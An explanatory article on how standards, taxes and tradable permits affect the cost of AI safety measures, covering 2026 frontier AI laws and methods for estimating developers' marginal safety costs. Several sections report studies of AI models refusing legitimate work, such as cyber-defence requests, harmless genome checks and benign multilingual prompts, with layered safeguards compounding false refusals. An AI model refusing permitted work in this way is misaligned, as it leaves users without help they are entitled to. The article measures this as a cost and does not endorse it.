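# How the choice between standards, taxes and permits affects the cost of AI safety measures, and how to estimate that cost

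## Safety measures, their costs and the rules that can require them

Governments can use standards, taxes or tradable permits to make firms reduce harm to other people. With artificial intelligence, the risk is that a system will injure people, help a user to injure them, or act outside anyone's control. Developers, the firms that train and release AI models, can lower this risk by testing a model before release, filtering its outputs, protecting its weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model) from theft, or delaying its release. All of these measures cost the developer something, and much of the benefit goes to other people. A developer that weighs only its own costs and revenues will therefore usually do less than the public would want.

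Suppose several developers are about to release models, and a regulator wants more testing than they have planned. The regulator can order every developer to run a given set of tests. It can let developers choose their own tests and charge them for any risk those tests have not dealt with. Or it can cap the developers' total untested risk, issue permits up to that cap, and let developers trade them. All three approaches could produce the same total amount of testing, but the cost may differ because different people decide how much each developer does.

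### Marginal cost

Economists compare the instruments using the marginal cost of safety, which is the extra cost of one more unit of risk reduction, for one developer or for all developers together. For example, a hypothetical developer's model has four points of risk before any testing. One round of testing and the resulting repairs remove one point.

| Round | Total cost so far | Marginal cost of this round |
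|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 million | $1 million |
| 2 | $3 million | $2 million |
| 3 | $7 million | $4 million |

The average round costs about $2.3 million, but the relevant figure for deciding whether to add the third is the $4 million that round costs. Costs rise in this example because the developer starts with the cheapest tests, perhaps an automated set of questions, and leaves the most expensive until last, such as paying virologists to spend weeks trying to get dangerous instructions out of the model. Real costs need not rise so steadily, and the first round may be the most expensive for a developer that has to build its testing software from scratch. Costs also differ between developers, which is largely why the choice between standards, taxes and permits affects total cost.

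### Standards, taxes and permits

A standard is a rule that each developer must meet. A design standard prescribes the measure itself, such as a list of tests or a yearly visit from an outside auditor. A performance standard prescribes a result and leaves the method open. It might require, for instance, that no released model give a novice working instructions for a nerve agent. Freedom over the method can save money. A developer might meet that requirement more cheaply by leaving certain chemistry papers out of the training data than by filtering answers, and a design standard requiring filters would remove that option. But under a performance standard the regulator has to check the result, which for a rare or hidden danger is much harder than checking that an audit took place. A uniform standard of either kind does not account for differences in marginal cost between developers. If the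 regulator orders three rounds of testing, the developer in the example spends $7 million, even if a rival could have removed one more point for a tenth of what the third round costs.

Under a tax on risk, a developer pays the government for each unit of residual risk, which is the risk that remains after its safety measures. The government can also tax a measurable stand-in for risk, such as the computing power ("compute") used in training. If the tax is $3 million a point, the developer in the example does the first two rounds, each of which costs less than the tax it saves, and skips the third. It has then spent $3 million on safety and owes $6 million in tax on the two points left. Only the $3 million is a resource cost, meaning labour or compute used up, or value lost. The $6 million is a transfer, because the developer loses the money but the government can spend it.

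With tradable permits, the government fixes how many units of risk, or of the stand-in, all developers together may create, and issues that many permits for them to trade. If the price settles at $3 million per permit, our developer behaves just as it did under the tax, doing two rounds and using two permits. It would do so even if the government had given it the permits for free, because it cannot sell a permit it uses. The government knows the total risk in advance but not the price, whereas under a tax it knows the price but not the total.

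AI researchers use "safety tax" or "alignment tax" to mean the capability, speed or usefulness that a model loses through a safety measure, not a payment to a government. For example, a filter meant to stop weapons questions may also turn away a toxicology student, and a second model that checks every answer makes the answers slower. "Performance cost of safety" is a clearer name for this loss, which is part of the marginal cost of safety. A lower alignment tax makes safety cheaper, while a lower government tax on residual risk gives developers less reason to pay for it.

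### Why the theory comes from pollution

Economists first studied this problem in pollution. A factory's smoke harms people who neither own the factory nor buy from it, and in *The Economics of Welfare* (1920) the Cambridge economist Arthur Pigou argued for taxes that make the owner take this harm into account. The Canadian economist John Dales proposed a market in rights to pollute in *Pollution, Property and Prices* (1968). From about 1970, governments began ordering power stations, refineries and carmakers to clean up on a large scale, which gave firms and ministries reason to ask whether the same clean air could cost less. In 1990 the United States Congress set up a market in permits for the sulphur dioxide that power stations emit. Emissions suited the theory because instruments in a chimney can measure them in tonnes, and the cost of removing a tonne varies a good deal from one plant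 to the next.

The economics of pollution control applies fairly directly to AI. Residual risk takes the place of emissions, and safety measures take the place of abatement, the economists' word for cutting emissions. Results that follow from the arithmetic of marginal cost also hold for AI, because the arithmetic doesn't depend on the type of harm.

Regulators can measure pollution at the chimney, but they have no equivalent meter for AI risk. California's frontier AI law, for instance, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Such an incident may never happen, and a regulator can learn little from a year without one about how likely it was. Regulators can count compute, and lawmakers already use it to decide which developers a law covers,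 but two models trained with the same compute may differ greatly in how dangerous they are. Findings about pollution that require only that firms' costs differ therefore apply to AI more or less unchanged, while those that depend on charging firms per tonne apply only as far as somebody can find a tolerable unit of risk.

### The law in December 2026

Four laws in the United States and the European Union govern frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. All four work through standards and disclosure requirements. None of them taxes AI risk or requires a tradable permit to create it, and both instruments remain proposals for AI.

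California was the first American state to act. Its SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces in full, requires large developers to publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a document describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. Frontier developers of any size must publish a transparency report with each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control that causes injury, within 15 days. If lives are in imminent danger, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

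New York's RAISE Act, as amended in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repeats most of this but requires more detail in the framework and shortens the 15-day deadline to 72 hours. SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also sets a 72-hour deadline. Unlike the other two states, Illinois requires large developers to pay an independent auditor each year to check their compliance. Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill on July 6, 2026, according to the National Law Review.

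The EU's AI Act covers more models. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, officials presume that a model poses "systemic risk" once its training has taken more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), a tenth of the American threshold. A provider can argue that its model does not belong in the category, and the Commission can add models below the threshold. Providers of systemic-risk models must evaluate them, including by adversarial testing (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave), assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents, and protect both the model and the hardware it runs on. The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fines.

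| Law | Whom the main duties cover | Dates | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with annual revenue above $500 million | In force since January 1, 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | As in California | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Illinois SB 315 | As in California | Takes effect January 1, 2027; framework and audit duties start January 1, 2028 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
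| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Providers of models above 10^25 operations, or of models the Commission designates | Duties since August 2, 2025, enforcement since August 2, 2026; models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2, 2027 | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The American laws are an unusual kind of standard because the developer writes most of it. California lists ten topics that a framework must cover, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities and the security of unreleased weights, but sets no level of safety that a model has to reach. The state can fine a developer for breaking its own framework, so a developer that promises less has less to be fined for. In Illinois, the auditor checks whether the developer followed the required process, not whether its models are safe, according to a comparison of the four laws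 by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. These laws are therefore design standards for paperwork and procedure more than for risk. Two developers can both comply while one spends many times more than the other on its last unit of risk reduction.

European rules come closer to a performance standard in places. Companies can sign the Code of Practice, a detailed guide, to show that they comply with the AI Act. According to METR, signatories must protect their models at least against insiders and against outside attackers who do not work for a state, but may choose how. Other parts resemble design standards, such as the recommendation that evaluators get at least twenty business days with a model before release. The developer still decides how much systemic risk is acceptable and must justify that decision to the EU's AI Office.

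A rule's compliance cost is only what it adds to the baseline, meaning what developers would have done and spent without it. These American laws may add little. California's legislators wrote in their bill that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" frameworks of this kind. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state bills with international rules by the think tank CSIS, found that the heavier proposals failed while modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. For a company that was already publishing a framework, the added cost may be some reporting staff, some legal advice and, in Illinois, an auditor's bill.

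New York and Illinois charge large developers a pro rata share of the state's cost of administering the law. This is not a tax on risk, because a developer cannot reduce its share by making its models safer. The compute threshold does not act as a price either. Under California's SB 53, a company just below 10^26 operations has no duties, one just above it has the duties of a frontier developer, and a further tenfold increase in compute does not change those duties.

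A developer that cared only about money would compare the likely fine with the cost of obeying the rule. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, California's maximum fine for one violation is 0.2% of that revenue, compared with 3% in the EU. A provider in Europe could not simply treat the fine as a fee, because the European Commission can also order corrective measures, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini notes. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission can also keep a model off the market in urgent cases before it has opened formal proceedings.

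The United States has no federal law of this kind. According to CSIS, an executive order of June 2026 set up only a voluntary arrangement for companies to give the government access to models before release. Some of the pressure for compulsory rules comes from the industry. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, called that month for mandatory testing for risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). The framework that Anthropic (2026) published alongside his call would also have developers engage external evaluators and disclose results and incidents as they go.

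Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, goes further. It outlines legislation that would require frontier developers to assess risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside their companies, and would let the government block risky training. It also proposes that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. None of this is law, but if Congress passed it, these would again be standards, though costlier than a duty to publish. The cost of the wait would come from delaying research by two or three months, so it would hardly show up in a developer's safety budget. A uniform wait would cost the most for the developer with the most to gain from starting on time.

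## Measuring what safety costs one developer

To estimate one developer's marginal cost of safety, an evaluator chooses a unit of safety, lists the costs, subtracts what the developer would have spent without the rule, and ranks the measures by cost per unit. The arithmetic is simple, and most of the disagreement will be over the inputs.

### Choosing a unit of safety

AI risk has no agreed unit like the tonne of sulphur dioxide, and the candidates give different answers about the same measure.

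Hours of testing are the easiest to count, because an accountant can take them from timesheets, but they measure effort rather than any reduction in risk. Ten hours with a virologist may reveal a danger that a thousand hours with undergraduates would miss, and testing lowers the risk only if the developer then repairs the model or holds it back. A rule that counted only hours would give developers a reason to buy the cheapest ones.

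The share of requests and answers that a filter checks comes closer to measuring a result, but it ignores how good the filter is. If harmful requests are spread evenly across the traffic, a filter that checks half of it and catches 95% of the harmful requests in that half stops about 48% of all harmful requests. A filter that checks all traffic but catches only 50% of harmful requests does about as well, yet scores twice as high on this measure. The measure also doesn't count the protection of model weights, since a thief who runs a stolen model doesn't send its traffic through the developer's filters.

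Regulators can count compute, but a developer can lower the count only by training or running models less. Testing and repairing a model does not reduce the count, and using a second model to check answers increases it if the count covers running models as well as training them.

Assessed hazard per month is the estimated probability that a model will contribute to a defined disaster in a given month. An assessor might judge that a model has a 100-in-a-million chance each month of contributing to an incident of the size that California's law describes, and that a new filter would lower this to 60 in a million. If one unit is a one-in-a-million chance per month, the filter removes 40 units. The same approach can cover every kind of safety measure, including delay. Holding the model back for two months avoids two months of hazard, or less if people who would have used it turn to something equally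 dangerous.

Its weakness is that it relies on an assessor's judgement of the hazard. Another assessor might say that the filter lowers the hazard from 10 in a million to 6, and the filter would then cost ten times as much per unit. The ranking of measures is more reliable than their estimated costs, because overstating every hazard tenfold doesn't change which measure is cheapest per unit. That doesn't help with comparisons between developers unless the same assessor judges both.

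| Unit | What an evaluator can count | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of testing | Timesheets and invoices | Skill of the testers, and whether repairs followed |
| Share of traffic screened | Requests and answers that pass through a filter | Quality of the filter, theft of weights, use inside the company |
| Compute | Arithmetic operations | Almost every safety measure |
| Assessed hazard per month | Nothing directly; experts estimate it | Any check against events |

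Of the four units, only assessed hazard can be used to compare a filter with security for the model's weights, so an evaluator will probably need it for the overall picture, along with a countable unit. For measures that do the same job, a narrower unit works better, such as the share of a fixed set of harmful requests that the model answers. Filters and safety training both change that share, and anyone with access to the model can repeat the test.

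### Listing the costs

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, wrote a guide for officials who estimate what a rule will cost (OECD, 2014). The guide's cost categories cover much of what a developer spends on safety. The OECD didn't have AI in mind, so the match between the first two columns below is a matter of judgement.

| Cost to the developer | OECD category | How to estimate it |
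|---|---|---|
| Writing the framework, transparency reports and incident reports | Administrative burden | Hours times pay |
| Reading the rule and deciding who does what | Implementation cost | Hours times pay, mostly in the first year |
| Staff who test, repair and secure models | Direct labour and overheads | Pay and pensions, plus a share of rent and management |
| Testing software and secure hardware | Equipment | Price, spread over its useful life |
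| Compute for tests and filters | Materials | Chip-hours times price |
| Auditors and specialist testers | External services | Invoices |
| Lost performance, wrongly refused requests, delay, forgone products | Opportunity and indirect costs | Lost profit, or the cost of making good the loss |

Paperwork is easy to see but may be one of the smaller costs. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026) cites an estimate that the average firm spends 1.34% of its labour costs on regulatory tasks. O'Keefe and Frazier also expect AI systems to take over some of this work, including running evaluations, compiling transparency reports and watching for incidents. That would reduce the costs in the top rows of the table more than those in the bottom row.

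A developer pays for equipment once but uses it for years, so the cost should be spread over those years. The OECD gives a formula from British guidance that converts a one-off cost into an equal annual cost by dividing it by {(1 + r)/r × [1 − 1/(1 + r)^t]}, where r is the interest rate and t is the number of years. At 7% interest, testing software that costs $10 million and lasts three years costs about $3.6 million a year. If a new kind of model makes the software useless after one year, the cost for that year is the full $10 million. AI testing tools may well have short useful lives, which can matter more than the purchase price.

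Evaluators can also count the same cost twice. The fees that New York and Illinois charge large developers are a transfer that pays for the regulator's staff, so an estimate should not add the fees to the staff's pay. The OECD recommends showing the regulator's full spending and its fee income separately. An evaluator would also count engineers' time twice by adding their pay for testing to the whole value of the product they would otherwise have built.

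The OECD excludes the bottom row from its definition of compliance costs, mainly because it is hard to estimate, but asks officials to mention such costs where they are large. Excluding it is reasonable for a rule on double-glazed windows, one of the OECD's own examples. For an AI developer, the bottom row could be most of the total cost, so an evaluator should at least try to estimate it.

Suppose a model would earn $100 million in profit a month for ten months, until better models replaced it, and its developer delays the release by two months. If rivals release the better models on schedule, the developer loses two months of profit, or $200 million. If the rivals have to wait as well, and all ten months of profit arrive two months later, the developer loses only the interest on $1 billion for two months, about $17 million at 10% a year. The delay costs the developer about twelve times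 as much when it waits alone. An evaluator who asks a company what a delay would cost should find out whether the company assumes its rivals would wait too.

The cost of forgone products is even harder to measure, because a developer's accounts don't record profits from products it never launched. O'Keefe and Frazier define this opportunity cost as the difference between what a firm's resources would have earned in their best use and what they earned in compliance. They suggest that it may outgrow compliance costs over time, as lost growth compounds. The evaluator can list the products that the developer dropped, with a probability and a profit for each, but the developer supplies the list and both numbers, and has a reason to exaggerate them.

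### Measuring lost performance

Most measurements of how much safety reduces performance come from reasoning models, which write out a chain of steps before they answer. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) concluded in *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* that the safety weaknesses of these models are often as bad as those of earlier models or worse. Developers therefore have a reason to give them extra safety training, but need to know how much reasoning ability it removes.

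Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR2*, give a formal definition. Let J be a model's average score on harmless reasoning tasks, such as mathematics and coding. The loss is then

T = max(J before safety training − J after it, 0).

A model that scores 60 before and 52 after has lost 8 points, and a model that improves has lost nothing. However, an average can hide losses on particular tasks. If safety training raises the mathematics score and lowers the coding score by the same amount, T is zero, although a customer who bought the model to write code is worse off.

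Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, measured how much safety training reduced the reasoning ability of s1.1-7B, an open reasoning model with about 7 billion parameters. They trained it on three published sets of safety examples and tested its reasoning on four benchmarks, from school arithmetic to graduate science. They suspected that much of the loss came from the examples being written in a different style from the model's own, so they repeated the training with examples the model had rephrased in its own words. The table gives percentages. The safety score is the average over three sets of harmful requests, and the last column comes from a fourth set, BeaverTails.

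| Safety training | Reasoning accuracy | Safe answers, three tests | Harmful answers, BeaverTails |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8 | 38.3 | 55.1 |
| DirectRefusal, original | 18.5 | 99.5 | 1.2 |
| DirectRefusal, rephrased | 48.7 | 96.3 | 1.9 |
| STAR-1, original | 40.7 | 98.4 | 17.1 |
| STAR-1, rephrased | 44.1 | 98.1 | 4.8 |
| R1-ACT, original | 21.1 | 98.4 | 40.0 |
| R1-ACT, rephrased | 42.3 | 98.4 | 39.9 |

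Ordinary training on DirectRefusal, a set of short refusals, lowered the model's accuracy from 58 points to 19. Training on rephrased versions of the same examples reduced the loss to 9 points, but left the model about 3 points less safe than ordinary training did. How much a safety measure reduces performance therefore depends heavily on how skilfully the developer carries it out, and an evaluator who tests a clumsy version will overstate the loss.

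Sun and colleagues go further and report no loss of general reasoning in models from 1.5 billion to 671 billion parameters. Training changes a model's weights in many small steps, each in a direction called a gradient. If g_s is the safety gradient, g_r the reasoning gradient and η the step size, one safety step lowers the reasoning score by approximately −η⟨g_s, g_r⟩. The brackets stand for the inner product, which is negative when the two directions conflict. When they do, the researchers subtract from g_s the part that points against g_r, namely (⟨g_s, g_r⟩/‖g_r‖²) g_r. What remains is at right angles to g_r, so the step does almost no harm to reasoning. The method requires reasoning problems alongside the safety examples and discards part of the safety signal. It replaces some of the lost performance with extra compute, which the evaluator should still count as a cost.

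Safety measures earlier in training can also add little to a developer's costs. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and added invented documents about AI systems behaving well, which made up about 1% of the text. They then posed dilemmas with one acceptable and one unacceptable choice. The share of unacceptable choices fell from 45% to 9%, and most of the gap remained after the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Average scores on seven capability benchmarks fell from 49% to between 45% and 47%. The researchers did only one run of each kind, so part of that drop of 2 to 4 points may be chance. The extra text would have added roughly 200 hours to a run of about 20,000 hours on one type of AI chip, not counting the work of generating the documents.

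These models are far smaller than the largest commercial ones, except for the largest that Sun and colleagues studied, and their makers had not tuned them for paying customers. The results show that safety training can remove most of a model's reasoning ability or almost none of it, but they don't include a figure for a current frontier model. A developer could measure the loss in its own model by running the same benchmarks before and after safety training.

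The performance loss is measured in benchmark points, but the cost curve is in dollars. The evaluator can convert the loss to dollars by estimating either the profit the developer would lose from lower sales or the cost of recovering the points through more training. The evaluator should use the smaller amount because the developer would choose the cheaper option. If a weaker model would reduce profit by $30 million but $12 million of extra training would restore its performance, the performance cost is $12 million.

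### Counting wrongly refused requests

A safety measure can make a model refuse legitimate requests without changing its benchmark scores. For *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) collected 2,390 legitimate requests that student teams had sent to language models while defending computer networks in an American college competition. The models refused 12.2% of them, with rates ranging from 6.6% for Meta's Llama-3.3-70B to 19.5% for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. OpenAI's GPT-4o refused 10.2%. The researchers counted vague answers as refusals, so the rate of flat refusals must have been lower.

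Refusal rates varied widely by task. The models refused 43.8% of requests about hardening a system against attack and 34.3% of those about analysing malicious software, but none about reading logs. They also refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned authorisation, compared with 11.6% of the rest, so a developer can't assume that honest customers will get past a filter by explaining that they have permission.

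All three models date from 2024, but more recent ones also refuse harmless work. In a test for *BioFirewall* (2026), a proposal for screening genome designs, researchers asked models to check 200 sequences, half of them harmless and half stand-ins for toxins. Claude Sonnet 5 declined to check 37 of the 100 harmless sequences and Claude Opus 4.8 declined 18. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted all 200 sequences, including the toxin stand-ins. In this test, even refusing a toxin was unhelpful, because the user was asking for a safety check.

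Refusals are also only part of what users lose. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (Yoon, Park and Ritter, August 2026) compared four open models with copies that other people had modified to remove the tendency to refuse. It used 1,800 harmless requests that look dangerous, in English, Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai, and GPT-5-mini judged which answer in each pair was more helpful. The paper defined the safety cost in a language as the share of comparisons that the modified copy won, and the marginal cost as the difference between that share and the share in English.

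The safer models lost comparisons more often in most of the other languages than in English, especially for the Qwen2.5 and Gemma-3 models. On two of the three sets of requests, the safer models refused only slightly more often than the unrestricted copies but still lost many comparisons, mainly because their answers contained fewer usable details and covered less. An evaluator who counts only refusals would miss this loss. The measure records how often an answer was worse, not by how much, so it doesn't give a cost in money.

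Protection was also weaker in most of the non-English languages than in English, despite the higher cost. Qwen3's safety training appeared to have a low cost in some languages only because it had little effect there. A developer with customers around the world should therefore measure cost and safety together in each language and weight the results by traffic. Testing in English alone would probably understate the cost per unit of protection.

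A developer does not bear all of the cost of a refusal. A network defender who gets no help loses time during an attack, but the developer loses money only if the defender cancels the subscription. If the defender then switches to a rival, part of the developer's loss is a transfer to that rival. The evaluator counts lost profit when estimating the developer's own cost curve, but counts the user's loss instead when estimating the cost to society, leaving out any profit that moves to a rival.

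### Subtracting the baseline

The costs described so far are those of safety measures, but the cost of a rule is only the spending it adds. In an OECD example, a rule makes 1,000 firms report monthly instead of quarterly, at $200 a report. The firms will spend $2.4 million a year on reports, but they were already spending $800,000, so the rule costs $1.6 million a year.

The amount to subtract for safety work that developers would do anyway is larger and less certain for AI, because they already test their models voluntarily. Suppose a rule requires a developer to screen all of its traffic and publish the results. The developer spends $1 billion a year on inference (running its models for users), and using a second model to check every answer adds 5%, or $50 million. Wrongly refusing customers loses it $3 million in sales, after deducting what serving them would have cost. Staff who maintain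 the filter and write the reports cost $20 million. But the developer was already screening four-fifths of its traffic and would have continued without the rule.

| $ million a year | With the rule | Without the rule | Added by the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| Lost sales | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Staff | 20 | 18 | 2 |
| Total | 73 | 60 | 13 |

The developer spends $73 million on screening, but the rule's net cost to the developer is $13 million, so the developer and the government could cite different figures and both be right. The OECD advises officials to report both gross and net costs when a rule leads firms to buy equipment, and doing so would help here too.

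Most of the uncertainty is in the middle column. The OECD warns officials not to assume that current practice will continue. If competition would have pushed this developer to halve its screening next year, its baseline would be about $30 million and the rule would cost $43 million. The rule would also do much more good, because it would prevent that cut. The 5% may also change, since Anthropic has made its own filters much cheaper to run.

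Consultations can skew the baseline in either direction. The OECD notes that the firms that answer officials' questions tend to have the best practices, and that regulators who want a rule may overestimate what firms already do, because that makes the rule look cheap. Companies that oppose a rule have the opposite incentive and may understate their plans. Firms may also test voluntarily because they expect regulation, in which case some of the $60 million is a cost of the rule, incurred before it took effect. Officials forecasting the cost have to resolve these questions before the rule takes effect.

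There are so few frontier developers that the evaluator can set a separate baseline for each. The OECD recommends dividing firms into groups this way when their practices vary widely.

The baseline should also include earlier laws. Suppose a developer spends $4 million a year to write and maintain the framework and reports that California requires, another $500,000 to meet New York's extra detail and 72-hour deadline, and $1.5 million to pay the auditor Illinois requires. The three laws together cost $6 million a year. Taken in that order, the Illinois law adds only $1.5 million. If it had come first, it would have cost nearly $6 million, because the developer would have had to write the framework to comply with it.

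The order also affects what repeal would save. If only California repealed its law, the developer would save almost nothing, because the other two states would still require the framework. Adding up the cost of each law as though it had come last gives a total of less than $2 million, but the whole package costs $6 million. An evaluator should therefore state whether a figure is the cost of one additional law or of the whole set.

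### Putting the measures in order

Once the evaluator has a unit of safety, a list of costs and a baseline, they can draw the developer's marginal cost curve. The textbook method is to calculate each measure's cost per unit of safety and order the measures from cheapest to most expensive. Each measure is then a step on the curve, with its width showing the safety it adds and its height showing its cost per unit.

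Xie and colleagues' results give a rough curve of this kind, measured in accuracy points instead of dollars. Of the six versions of safety training, the original STAR-1 and the original R1-ACT can be excluded, because for each of them another version was at least as safe and left the model better at reasoning. The other four form the steps of the curve.

| Move to | Safety points gained | Accuracy points lost | Accuracy lost per safety point |
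|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal, rephrased | 58.0 | 9.1 | 0.16 |
| STAR-1, rephrased | 1.8 | 4.6 | 2.6 |
| R1-ACT, rephrased | 0.3 | 1.8 | 6 |
| DirectRefusal, original | 1.1 | 23.8 | 22 |

Raising the share of safe answers from 38% to 96% lowers reasoning accuracy only slightly, but the last point or so lowers it more than a hundred times as much per point. The estimates for the later steps are uncertain, since gains of a point or less may come down to a handful of answers. They also depend on how safety is measured. If the evaluator counts harmful answers on BeaverTails instead, STAR-1 and R1-ACT drop out, because rephrased DirectRefusal beats them on both safety and reasoning. Only two steps remain, and the second lowers accuracy by about 43 points for each point of safety gained.

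Each step in this table also replaces one set of training examples with another. The textbook method assumes that each measure has the same cost and effect whatever else the firm does. *Constructing Carbon Abatement Cost Curves* (Glenk, Meier and Reichelstein, 2025) shows how far this assumption can mislead, using European cement plants. It covers nine ways to cut a plant's carbon dioxide emissions, including finer grinding, other fuels, recycled concrete and several kinds of carbon capture, many of which affect one another. For instance, a kiln that captures the carbon dioxide from heated limestone has less to capture once the plant has replaced some of the limestone with recycled concrete.

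A plant that can either adopt or skip each of nine measures has 2^9, or 512, combinations to choose from. For each level of emissions, the researchers looked for the cheapest combination that kept the plant at or below that level. They then divided the extra annual cost between neighbouring levels by the extra tonnes saved. Only 18 combinations were efficient, meaning that no other combination cut emissions as much for the same money or less.

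The curve through those 18 combinations did not rise steadily, because some steps were cheaper than the ones before them. A plant facing a carbon price would skip an expensive step to reach the cheaper ones after it. Nine of the 18 were not a plant's best choice at any price. At €85 a tonne, the average price in 2023, a plant would cut its emissions by 34%. At €126, it would swap one cement ingredient for another, add a capture kiln, and cut them by 78%.

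Safety measures are likely to interact in the same way. Suppose a filter on users' questions costs $10 million a year, a filter on the model's answers costs $12 million, and each alone stops 60% of harmful exchanges. That is about $170,000 per percentage point for the question filter and $200,000 for the answer filter. If their misses are unrelated, the two together let through 40% of 40%, or 16%, and stop 84%. Adding the answer filter to the question filter therefore stops only 24 points more, at $500,000 a point. If both filters miss the same exchanges, adding the answer filter stops no more harmful exchanges.

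Interactions between measures can also make a combination cost less than the measures would separately. Once a developer has built a system that sends every answer through one checking model, adding a second check by the same model may cost very little. The first check then looks expensive and later ones cheap, so the cost curve can fall after a high step.

False refusals from separate safeguards don't simply add up either. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an open model from 2023, and sent it 100 harmless requests. The model refused 8% of them with no safeguards, between 8% and 39% with one safeguard at a time, and 83% with all seven. Sixty of the requests were refused in at least one of the single-safeguard tests, so an evaluator working from those tests would have expected the full stack to refuse 60%. It refused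 those 60 and another 23 that had got past every safeguard individually.

On a second set of 400 harmless requests, the model alone refused 16% and the full stack refused all but two. No company could sell a product that refuses so many harmless requests, so a commercial developer would tune its filters to work together. But the tuning takes staff time, and testing each filter separately would not have shown that it was necessary.

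The evaluator has to test each combination of safety measures as a whole. Ten measures make 1,024 combinations, which is too many to test, but the developer can rule out most of them because it would never deploy them. For each of the few dozen left, the evaluator records cost, safety and false refusals together. It then discards every combination that another one beats on both cost and safety, and plots the rest as a step curve of cost against safety.

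## Adding up costs under a standard, a tax and tradable permits

An evaluator who has a marginal cost curve for each developer can add up the total cost of meeting a safety target. That total depends on how the rule divides the work among developers. In the example below, a tax and tradable permits produce the same total cost and the same marginal cost, while a uniform standard costs 36% more for the same amount of safety.

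### Three developers and one target

Three developers each have a model with 20 units of risk, measured as assessed hazard per month. Removing *a* units costs a developer ½·*c*·*a*² million dollars, where *c* is 1 for developer 1, 2 for developer 2 and 4 for developer 3. The marginal cost is the slope of that curve, *c*·*a*. I use a smooth curve to keep the arithmetic simple, though real cost curves have steps. The regulator wants the developers to remove 21 of their combined 60 units.

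A uniform standard makes each developer remove seven units of residual risk. The regulator could instead tax residual risk at $12 million per unit. Each developer would then remove units until removing another would cost more than $12 million, which happens where c·a = 12.

| | Developer 1 | Developer 2 | Developer 3 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard: units removed | 7 | 7 | 7 | 21 |
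| Standard: cost, $ million | 24.5 | 49 | 98 | 171.5 |
| Standard: marginal cost, $ million | 7 | 14 | 28 | |
| Tax: units removed | 12 | 6 | 3 | 21 |
| Tax: cost, $ million | 72 | 36 | 18 | 126 |
| Tax: marginal cost, $ million | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |

The table shows resource costs, which exclude tax payments. The tax saves $45.5 million because developer 1, which can reduce risk cheaply, does more of the risk reduction and developer 3 does less.

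Tightening the target also costs more under the standard. If each developer has to remove another third of a unit, the extra unit costs about (7 + 14 + 28)/3, or $16.3 million, compared with about $12 million under the tax.

To set the right tax, the regulator adds up how many units the three developers would remove at a tax rate of t. The total is t + t/2 + t/4, or 1.75t, which equals the target of 21 when t is 12. The regulator needs to know all three cost curves to do this, and if it misjudges them, the developers will remove a total other than 21 units.

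With tradable permits, the regulator issues 39 permits, one for each unit of risk it will allow, and gives 13 to each developer. At a price of $12 million per permit, developer 1 still removes 12 units, so it needs only eight permits and sells five. Developer 2 needs 14 and buys one, and developer 3 needs 17 and buys four. Sales match purchases, so the market settles at that price. At $10 million, the developers would remove only 17.5 units in total and want 42.5 permits, so they would bid the price up. The resource cost is again $126 million.

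### Why equal marginal costs give the lowest total

If two developers have different marginal costs, they can do the same total work for less money by shifting some of it to the one with the lower marginal cost. McKitrick (2005), in *Environmental Economics*, gives an example with two polluters. The last unit of pollution control cost firm A $1,200 and firm B $200. If A pays B $300 to do one more unit and does one fewer itself, A saves $900, B gains $100, and pollution stays the same. The firms can keep gaining from such trades until their marginal costs are equal.

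The general proof takes a few lines. Let C_i(a_i) be what developer i spends to remove a_i units, and let A be the target. The regulator wants to minimise the sum of all the C_i(a_i) while the a_i add up to A. The Lagrangian, which combines the cost with the constraint, is

L = Σ C_i(a_i) − λ(Σ a_i − A).

Setting its derivative with respect to each a_i to zero gives C_i′(a_i) = λ for every developer, so their marginal costs must be equal. The value of λ is also the cost of raising the target by one unit, which is $12 million in the example.

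A tax satisfies this condition without anyone dividing up the work. A developer that starts with e_i units of risk minimises C_i(a_i) + t(e_i − a_i) by choosing a_i so that C_i′(a_i) = t. With permits at a price p, a developer that received w_i permits for free minimises C_i(a_i) + p(e_i − a_i − w_i) by choosing a_i so that C_i′(a_i) = p. This equation does not contain w_i, so giving developer 3 all 39 permits would change how much each developer pays but not how much risk each one removes. This assumes that no developer is large enough to influence the permit price.

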